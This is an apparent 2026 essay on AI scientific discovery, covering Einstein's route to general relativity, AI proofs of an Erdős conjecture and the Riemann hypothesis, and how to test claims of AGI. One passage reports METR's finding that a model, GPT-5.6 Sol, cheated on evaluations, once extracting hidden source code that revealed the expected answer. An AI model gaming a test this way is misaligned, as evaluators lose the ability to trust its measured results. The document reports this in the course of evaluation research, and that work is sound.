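A count of symbols supports him. Newton's theory gives each object two masses, one for how hard it is to accelerate and one for how strongly gravity pulls it. Recording that their ratio is 1 to within a billionth takes about 30 bits, which a theory in which the two must be equal saves. But adding "the two masses are equal" to Newton's theory saves the same bits and takes far fewer symbols than bringing in curved geometry. On the evidence available in 1907, the shorter description was therefore the one that left the equality unexplained.

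Einstein reached the explanation by imagining physical situations. A person falling from a roof would feel no weight, and someone in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor as they do on Earth. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of this step because they have no experience of the physical world. He recommends world models, which are AI systems that simulate an environment and let an agent act in it.

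The argument does not support a conclusion this strong. The lack of prediction errors would matter for a system that could change its theory only by reducing them, but a trained model can also reason about a problem without such a signal. People did not get their ability to understand curved space from such a signal either, since understanding it did not help their ancestors have more children.

The literature also contained a contradiction between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly over any distance, and special relativity, which doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could spot contradictions like this, but he considers choosing the right solution much harder.

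Einstein's elevator thought experiment didn't require physical experience either. By Newton's laws, an object dropped from height h in an elevator accelerating at g is at height h − ½gt² above the floor after t seconds. An object dropped on Earth follows the same formula, so a student could see the match on paper. Einstein went further by assuming that the match holds for all of physics, including light. While a beam of light crosses an elevator three meters wide, the floor rises by less than the width of a proton. If the match holds for light, gravity must bend light by the same amount, which is too small for anyone to have noticed in a real elevator or felt in their body.

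A world model would not obviously help with that step. If it had learned from ordinary videos, light in its simulated elevator would travel in straight lines. A model that bent the light correctly would already contain much of the answer.

Zahavy's argument also rests on one historical discovery and no new experiments. He cites the orbital study as evidence that models learn shortcuts instead of laws, but Liu and colleagues showed within weeks of his paper that different training choices could largely correct that failure. He makes a good case that fitting the measurements of 1907 more closely would not have led to general relativity, but he leaves open whether a language model could reach the theory by reasoning.

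### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that AI has not matched this kind of discovery but see no fundamental limit on its creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

- Category A is a new solution or capability, such as a device or a better prediction.
- Category B is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws.
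- Category C is a new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus or general relativity.

As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues had found AI discoveries in the first two categories but none in the third. They also think the field has been moving away from the third. Early programs looked for explicit equations in data, while the best-known recent systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, predict very accurately without offering a theory. They attribute this shift to what developers chose to build, and do not treat it as a law of AI.

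The lack of Category C discoveries by AI is weaker evidence than it looks. Very few human physicists have made one either, capable AI systems have existed for only a few years, and such a discovery can take decades to recognize. The proofs that AI systems produced later in 2026 are relevant to the same question in mathematics.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI systems lack judgment about which new ideas are worth the effort. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write. Good physicists can sense which questions are deep and answerable, but they rarely write down how they choose, so models have little to learn it from. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that most experts would accept, whereas Einstein worked for years on a problem that few of his colleagues thought urgent. This is much the same difficulty as Cao and Yang's verifier gap. Unlike a lack of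 physical experience, it might be remedied in training by letting systems propose principles, derive their consequences and keep working on unpopular ones for a long time.

Shalyt and colleagues recommend both invented worlds and time-locked models as controls. AI systems might find simple theories in invented worlds and rediscover relativity from old text, yet produce nothing comparable in present-day physics. In that case, the obstacle might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test.

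Testers could also use time-locked models to study judgment separately from invention. In 1913 Einstein's unfinished theory of gravity had rivals, including one by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström. Testers could give a model locked to that year the competing theories without their authors' names and ask which deserved more work. One such choice would prove little, because the model could guess and a sensible judge might have picked Nordström's theory, which was simpler and, unlike Einstein's at the time, had no known mathematical fault. Testers would need to use many such disputes from different sciences and compare the model's choices with those of scientists at the time.

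## What AI proofs of 2026 show about new concepts

A mathematician can solve a problem that someone else has stated, or build a theory that gives others new things to define, ask and calculate. A computer can check whether a proof solves a problem, but there is no such check for a theory, because its value depends on whether others can use its ideas. Andrew Wiles solved a problem and developed new theory in the 1990s when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Mathematicians have used the methods of his proof ever since, though they have found few uses for the theorem itself.

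Two AI results from 2026 can help us examine how much theory can come with a solved problem. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If five grid steps make one unit, a point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column. It is also one unit from those three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have 12 partners instead of four, which makes about 6n pairs. Some longer distances can be reached by even more combinations of grid steps,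 so with a well-chosen scale the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n.

The best grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) reports that, for infinitely many values of n, its model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This improves on the grids only when n is extremely large. If C were 0.5, for example, the grid's exponent would stay above 1.014 until n had more than a quadrillion digits.

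The model started from a known way of understanding the grid, which treats each grid point as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian integer factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of each gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both points lie at a distance of √65 from the origin. Multiplying factors from more primes of this kind gives more points at the same distance from the origin.

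OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, whose richer symmetries produce many more unit distances. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well, but nobody had expected them to matter for points in a plane.

People chose the question but had little part in finding the argument. The paper has no human authors, according to Computational Complexity (2026), although one researcher ran the model and two others checked its proof. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. It gave the model the question as one of a collection of Erdős problems, and the model chose the approach.

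Experts disagree about how original the approach was. The number theorist Arul Shankar told OpenAI that the paper shows models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more cautious in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both descriptions fit because the model, in Boden's terms, combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. It also changed how the problem was represented. That change would have been larger if the model had been the first to connect distances with prime numbers, but Erdős's own construction already had an explanation in terms of factorization.

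Jacob Tsimerman, who contributed to a companion paper, explains the result without appealing to a new concept. He told Scientific American that AI models can try all the known methods and persist in difficult territory for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed. The conjecture was false, so the model could not have proved it, but several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought that a proof would have been richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need insights that apply to other problems.

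Thomas Bloom, another contributor, asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better and answered "a moderated yes". The result suggests that number theory can produce many more geometric constructions than people had suspected, and he expected number theorists to try it on other open problems. Sawin's value for δ shows that a person could understand the argument and improve it, but this improvement is weak evidence of a reusable concept because it concerns the same problem.

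### How the Riemann proof works

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on the line in the complex plane with real part ½. This would limit how irregular the primes can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error in this formula never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which is 1,000 when counting up to a million.

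Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

1. The proof sets a ceiling on certain sums over the primes, which measure how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. At every point x in some arbitrarily distant intervals, the sums stay below a bound only slightly larger than √x.
2. A zero to the right of the line would make such sums swing too widely. If its real part were 0.7, the swings would be on the scale of x^0.7. When x is a trillion, that is about 250 million, while √x is only a million. No such zero can exist.
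3. Zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of the line, so a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7. With nothing on the right, there is nothing on the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Alpöge traces it to a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated five times, there are at most 20 solutions.

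A repeated zero shows up in a polynomial's derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain acts as one more repetition. For a sum over primes up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, or about a million when x is a trillion.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. He also had a simpler setting where two quite different ideas, one of them new, worked together, and he steered the search toward the corresponding setting for the primes. Claude then supplied much of the advanced theory, including the suggestion that the chain should have √x lifts. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

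This division rests on the recollection of one participant, Alpöge, who relied on summaries written by Claude for the parts he understood least. His account is therefore least reliable where the model contributed most. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Erdős result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, while the Riemann proof is evidence of how deep a model's contribution can be when an expert guides it.

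The question of credit also affects the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On December 4, Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided what to do. The prize rules date from before AI could do such work.

### Seventeen million lines

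Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code rather than a paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The files contain about 17 million lines, and Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading them would take more than 13 years of full-time work. Alpöge also had a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem began with the statement that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. He called the draft "slop" and kept it to himself.

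Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis and that several independently written checkers accept it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming ordinary set theory is sound.

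The length of a proof's code is a poor guide to how many new ideas the proof contains. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, a theorem people had already proved. On November 25, five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 300,000 lines, with a compact edition of about 76,000.

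Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, said soon after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett links the remark to an article dated the day before the shorter proof came out. More explanations have appeared since, but they don't yet explain the hardest part. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, shows how the hypothesis follows from the main inequality. It reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear Thorne speak about the proof.

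A readable guide can also explain a different argument from the one in the code. Torres describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written proof published with it. Anyone who learns the Riemann proof from a guide has to check that the guide follows the code. Naskręcki's guide helps by linking each step to the relevant lines.

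### Whether a proof has to explain

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. Very long logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write one without understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution needs to be both. *After Math* is about Navier–Stokes. Their *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* makes a similar case against the Riemann proof, and adds that a traditional proof lets readers check the result for themselves, at least in principle.

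They accept that a readable argument can fail too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, for example, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument also depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

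Cutts argues that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable checker has to accept the Riemann code as a proof. She contrasts this view with that of the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who had said a year earlier that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, and would not care that it existed. Cutts has the better case on whether the code counts as a proof. If a proof had to be understood, the same 17 million lines would not be a proof today but would become one, unchanged, once somebody understood them. But her argument concerns whether the theorem is true, and De Toffoli and Duede agree that Lean can settle that. Their main complaint is that mathematicians wanted more than the answer, and that objection stands even if the code counts as a proof.

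Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, treats understanding as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. The best digested has a readable proof, the next has a clear strategy but needs a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof is the least digested. In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, Tao asks mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, checking and simplifying. He considers it most valuable when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

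In September, while Navier–Stokes was still open, Tao (2026) also warned that an AI solution could come too early and keep the problem from leading to further advances. Knowing the answer would not greatly change weather forecasting, for instance, so much of the problem's value lay in the mathematics people would develop to solve it. A solution that nobody can learn from would remove the incentive to develop that mathematics without providing it.

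Others are more impressed by the new ideas the proof may contain. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol and thinks people will remember it as the moment AI overtook them in mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities also expect mathematicians to find new ideas in it. The comparison with Go is imperfect because spectators could see the whole move at once and watch it help win the game, whereas mathematicians still have to find the equivalent idea in the proof's code.

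### Concepts that nobody has grasped

The Riemann code could be a valid proof without containing any new concept. Theta lifts are decades old, and Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted by Quanta, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The best candidate for something new is the use of long chains of lifts in place of repeated zeros. Whether that is a concept or an ingenious trick depends on what else mathematicians can do with it.

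Cao and Yang proposed testing whether a concept shortens solutions across many tasks and brings new ones within reach. Neither test requires human understanding, so a definition in the Lean code could be a useful concept before any person had read it. Mock theta functions are a partial precedent. Srinivasa Ramanujan described 17 of them in a 1920 letter without defining precisely what they had in common, and mathematicians proved theorems about them for eight decades before Sander Zwegers explained in 2002 what kind of object they were. But Ramanujan had identified his examples, whereas there may be nothing to distinguish a useful idea in 17 million lines of code from the routine steps around it.

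McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis for families of number systems, though the extension still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalized as part of it. The method therefore works for more than one statement, but this was the most obvious next problem, and Alpöge had expected the method to work on it. Success on a question that isn't about the zeros of such functions would be much stronger evidence.

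Researchers could look for that kind of reuse before people understand the proof, using a test like the one for GPT-6 Astra's saved tools. One copy of a model would get the definitions and lemmas that are new in the Riemann code, another would get only the standard library, and both would try the same open problems from other fields. The model would have to be trained before November 2026, or the second copy might already have learned the ideas in training. If the first copy solved more problems by repeatedly using the same few definitions, those definitions would be working as concepts, at least for the model. They would become part of human mathematics only when people could use them in their own work.

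Alpöge thinks the right concepts are still missing. McBurnett reports his view that when something in mathematics is truly difficult, "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, the proof's length suggests that no one has yet found the definitions that would make it short. Sernau's version is about 58 times shorter, but removing repetition and unnecessary detail could account for that. A new definition that cut the first step to a few pages and then helped with a different problem would be stronger evidence of a new concept, whether a person or a model thought of it.

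## Judging whether a present system is general

In February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that leading language models already had general intelligence. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they said what they meant by the term and answered objections. Some of their critics dispute what the models can do, while others dispute whether behavior can show intelligence at all, which no new test result would settle.

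### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Erika Johnson, summarizing the argument for UC San Diego, explains that they look for strong performance in each of several domains. They don't require a system to think like people or surpass them. Nor do they require it to be perfect or master every task, which no person does either.

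Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes four writers' view that clear cases don't need an exact threshold, since people obviously have general intelligence and a pocket calculator obviously lacks it. The four accept that any such threshold would be arbitrary. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the four would judge machines the same way.

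Chen and his co-authors sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test, where a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery. They held that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and they didn't require the third because so few people reach it.

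They answer most objections by pointing out that we don't demand the same of people or of other possible minds. People have false memories, so they too state falsehoods. We would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, so they don't think a model needs a body. Nor do they think it needs to set its own goals, since the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked. Models need far more examples than children do, but they argue that slow learning doesn't diminish the resulting ability, just as a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one.

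The chess answer works only if "general" means breadth. For Chollet, the two masters have the same skill, but the faster learner is more intelligent. Someone who means efficient learning by "general" can therefore accept everything Chen and his co-authors say about performance and still reject their conclusion.

### Whether behavior is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, so it is reasonable to consider where they came from. A big enough table could list a good reply to every message anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin knows that nobody could build it, since a 30-character keyboard allows about 10¹⁴⁸ messages of 100 characters, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Similarly, a shopper who can usually recognize fruit at a glance has reason to check more closely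 once she learns that someone has been making convincing imitations.

He is right that a system's history counts as evidence, as it does in cases of contamination. But no model can store more than a tiny fraction of Maudlin's table, so it must be doing something other than looking up replies. Testers can find out whether what it does also works on unfamiliar tasks.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) thinks only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models to predict text, and in his view that mechanism explains their behavior without any appeal to intelligence. He would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does. No system could pass this test, and people would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Saying that a model predicts the next word describes what developers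 trained it to do, but doesn't explain how it solves a particular equation.

*Nature* also printed a short reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen's group of mistaking benchmark scores for the flexibility that AGI originally meant. They recall an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they hadn't seen before, though nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly.

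The best evidence from Quattrociocchi and his co-authors concerns judgments about news sources. Language models often gave a source the same rating as human evaluators did, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. The researchers conclude that similar behavior gives "no insight" into the underlying process. Their own example counts against this, because the difference appeared in behavior once they looked at cases with poor evidence. A difference in mechanism matters for generality when it makes a system fail at some task, and testing a wider set of tasks can reveal the failure.

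*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't cover all of those requirements. If so, someone should build tests for the rest.

### Whether the models are broad enough

Another commenter at Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed that the standard in *Nature* shifts. The definition refers to what people can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body, Chen and his co-authors call the requirement a bias toward humans. A disembodied alien might be brilliant without being able to do almost everything a person can. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities, and a model can have reached that level in one sense but not in another.

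Todd gives the most useful reply because he lists the failures. Writing early in 2026, he called models "impressively general, but not yet AGI". He accepted that they were superhuman at recalling facts and expert at programming tasks that take several hours. But he thought they were worse than almost everyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also thought they did badly at dealing with people trying to cheat them, learning from long experience, and knowing how confident to be.

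This exposes a gap in the comparison with individual people. Nobody can do everything, but the tasks most adults can't do tend to need years of training, whereas Todd's models failed at tasks that adults generally manage without any. Counting only a system's successes leaves out such failures.

Some of the list is out of date. Todd said models often failed at simple web navigation. In September, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI also gave it a way to keep notes and search its earlier work when a programming session becomes too long for it to consider all at once. That may help with long projects, but the launch announcement includes no results for tasks like the bathroom example.

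Todd argues that even if models are already intelligent enough and need only better software around them, we don't have AGI until someone builds that software. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when it kept its memory, which shows how much such software can matter. The jump also supports Todd's argument, because the claim of generality then applies to the model and software together.

### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

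In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), dated a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society looked for Astra's results on the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI over the years. These include the Turing test; the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home; and the Employment Test, in which a machine has to do ordinary paid jobs.

There was much less evidence than the announcements suggested. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers can't account for. Astra had plenty of benchmark scores, but nobody had directly tested it on several of the other proposed abilities. The society also points out that a stronger internal model, not Astra, produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, though Astra helped to formalize and check it. Someone who credits Astra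 with the proof is making a claim about OpenAI's models as a group.

The comparison includes ten tasks from a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000. At those odds, the bet is fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning.

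| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn published proofs into a form a computer can check |

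A panel of judges will decide the bet, which excludes physical tasks. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

When Astra launched, Marcus wrote in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is one participant's opinion, since no judges have ruled. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests the last task is within reach, although the judges would want 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, but those games are much smaller than most commercial ones.

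Passing requires eight of the ten tasks, so a system that did all six of the easier ones would still need two of the hardest four. Hardly any human could pass. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which is reasonable, but a score of six would not be strong evidence against it.

### Unevenness and reliability

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. This gap doesn't prove that Astra is brilliant at mathematics and poor at office work, because the tests may differ in difficulty. Without human results on both tests, nobody can say which score is further from the human level. The 41.4% was also the best AutomationBench score in OpenAI's comparison, and more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

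Comparing models gives firmer evidence. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. On another combined index, produced by the firm Artificial Analysis and included in OpenAI's own launch table, Astra came fourth of six models. Two reasonable combined indices can therefore put different models ahead.

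Epoch AI also compared models with human workers by giving the models tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, averaging 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. None met the employee standard. The tasks come from one small research organization, so a bank or a hospital might get different results.

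Other November results are also mixed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He says its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but found it weak at software engineering. Ranking first is weak evidence of breadth because they chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

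An average score also hides how often a system fails at any one job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures make k about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have about a 26% chance at a task that takes a person eight hours. To be 99% reliable, it would have to stick to tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. The last figure stretches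 the curve well beyond where it is trustworthy, but it shows why a model that can sometimes do an afternoon's work might still be a frustrating assistant.

Measurements of later models are less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks had become too easy to give a precise estimate. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

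*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks whose results a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

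The clearest weakness of AI systems in late 2026 seems to be work that can't be checked automatically. This fits how developers train models, since they can reward a correct proof millions of times but can't easily reward a good choice of research question.

### Whether critics keep moving the standard

A reader might suspect that no result would ever satisfy the critics. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer says that people from 1995 would call today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine masters a skill we thought only people could have, we decide that the skill was mechanical all along.

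Sometimes that happens, but people also drop a test because they have learned that it measured the wrong thing. Before Deep Blue, many expected that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would have to think in a general way. Deep Blue beat the champion but could only play chess, which showed that the expectation was false. People could therefore reject chess as a test of general intelligence without changing what they meant by "general".

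The Turing test has a similar weakness. In the study of GPT-4.5, judges identified the model as human much more often than they did the actual humans. If the test measured how human someone is, the model should not have scored higher than people, so the judges were evidently relying on something else, such as a casual style.

An honest correction to a test keeps the property being tested fixed and explains why the test failed to measure it. The explanation should predict that the system will fail at some other task, as Deep Blue did at everything except chess. It should also apply to people, so a critic who drops the bar exam because models pass it from memory should have the same doubts about a student who memorized past papers. A critic who accepts that a system has the property and then demands more has changed the standard, for example from "as good as most adults" to "able to win a Nobel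 Prize".

It also matters when an objection was made. Before any model came close to saturating ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warned that doing so would not prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of inventing the caveat afterward. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, saying that he helped develop the ten-ability definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the harder tasks in his bet. But the bet is ten months older than the definition. Forrester's complaint still has some force, since a critic who holds two standards should say which one a system has to meet.

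Enthusiasts also change the standard. Fortune (2026) reports that when Huang declared in March that AI had achieved AGI, he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman's question about whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang added that the company didn't have to stay that valuable, because "you didn't say forever".

Fixing the standard in advance prevents much of this. In 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI producing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Litt had also raised concerns about how Marcus and Brundage framed their mathematics task, and they softened it. Such a revision is harmless when both sides agree to it openly before the result is known.

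### How to test a claim of generality

In the Information Age article on Astra, AI researcher Toby Walsh suspects that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test for it. A claim that a system is general can still be assessed by a fixed procedure.

1. State which meaning of "general" is being claimed, and what result would refute it. As Majumdar argues, the claim has to name a distribution of tasks too.

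2. Fix the system before testing starts. That includes the model, the harness, the tools, how long the model may reason and how much help people give it. OpenAI's launch scores for Astra are the best at any effort setting, so the row of scores may not describe any one configuration. If a company wants to count several models as one system, the software should choose between them without human help, and every test should use the same combination. Otherwise the company is offering a box of specialists.

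3. Choose the people for comparison, and give them the same tools, enough time and a reason to do well. For a claim about replacing workers, they should be workers in that job. For a claim about ordinary human breadth, they should be ordinary adults, each of whom takes the whole set of tests.

4. Use tasks that people wrote after the model's training ended. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. On a new version built from flaws of the previous three months, it scored 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so not all of the drop is due to familiarity. Testers can separate the two by having human experts attempt both sets.

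5. Report experience, cost and failures. Experience includes practice on similar tasks in training, which only the developer can disclose. Of OpenAI's October mathematics results, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew neither the procedure nor the failure rate, and so couldn't tell whether the method would work outside mathematics. Costs need a definition as well. The $13 or so that testers paid for a person's attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game shrinks to 0.067 cents if, as ARC Prize also calculated, one counts only the electricity equivalent of the energy the brain uses.

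6. Publish the ability profile before any total, and include the system's reliability at different task lengths.

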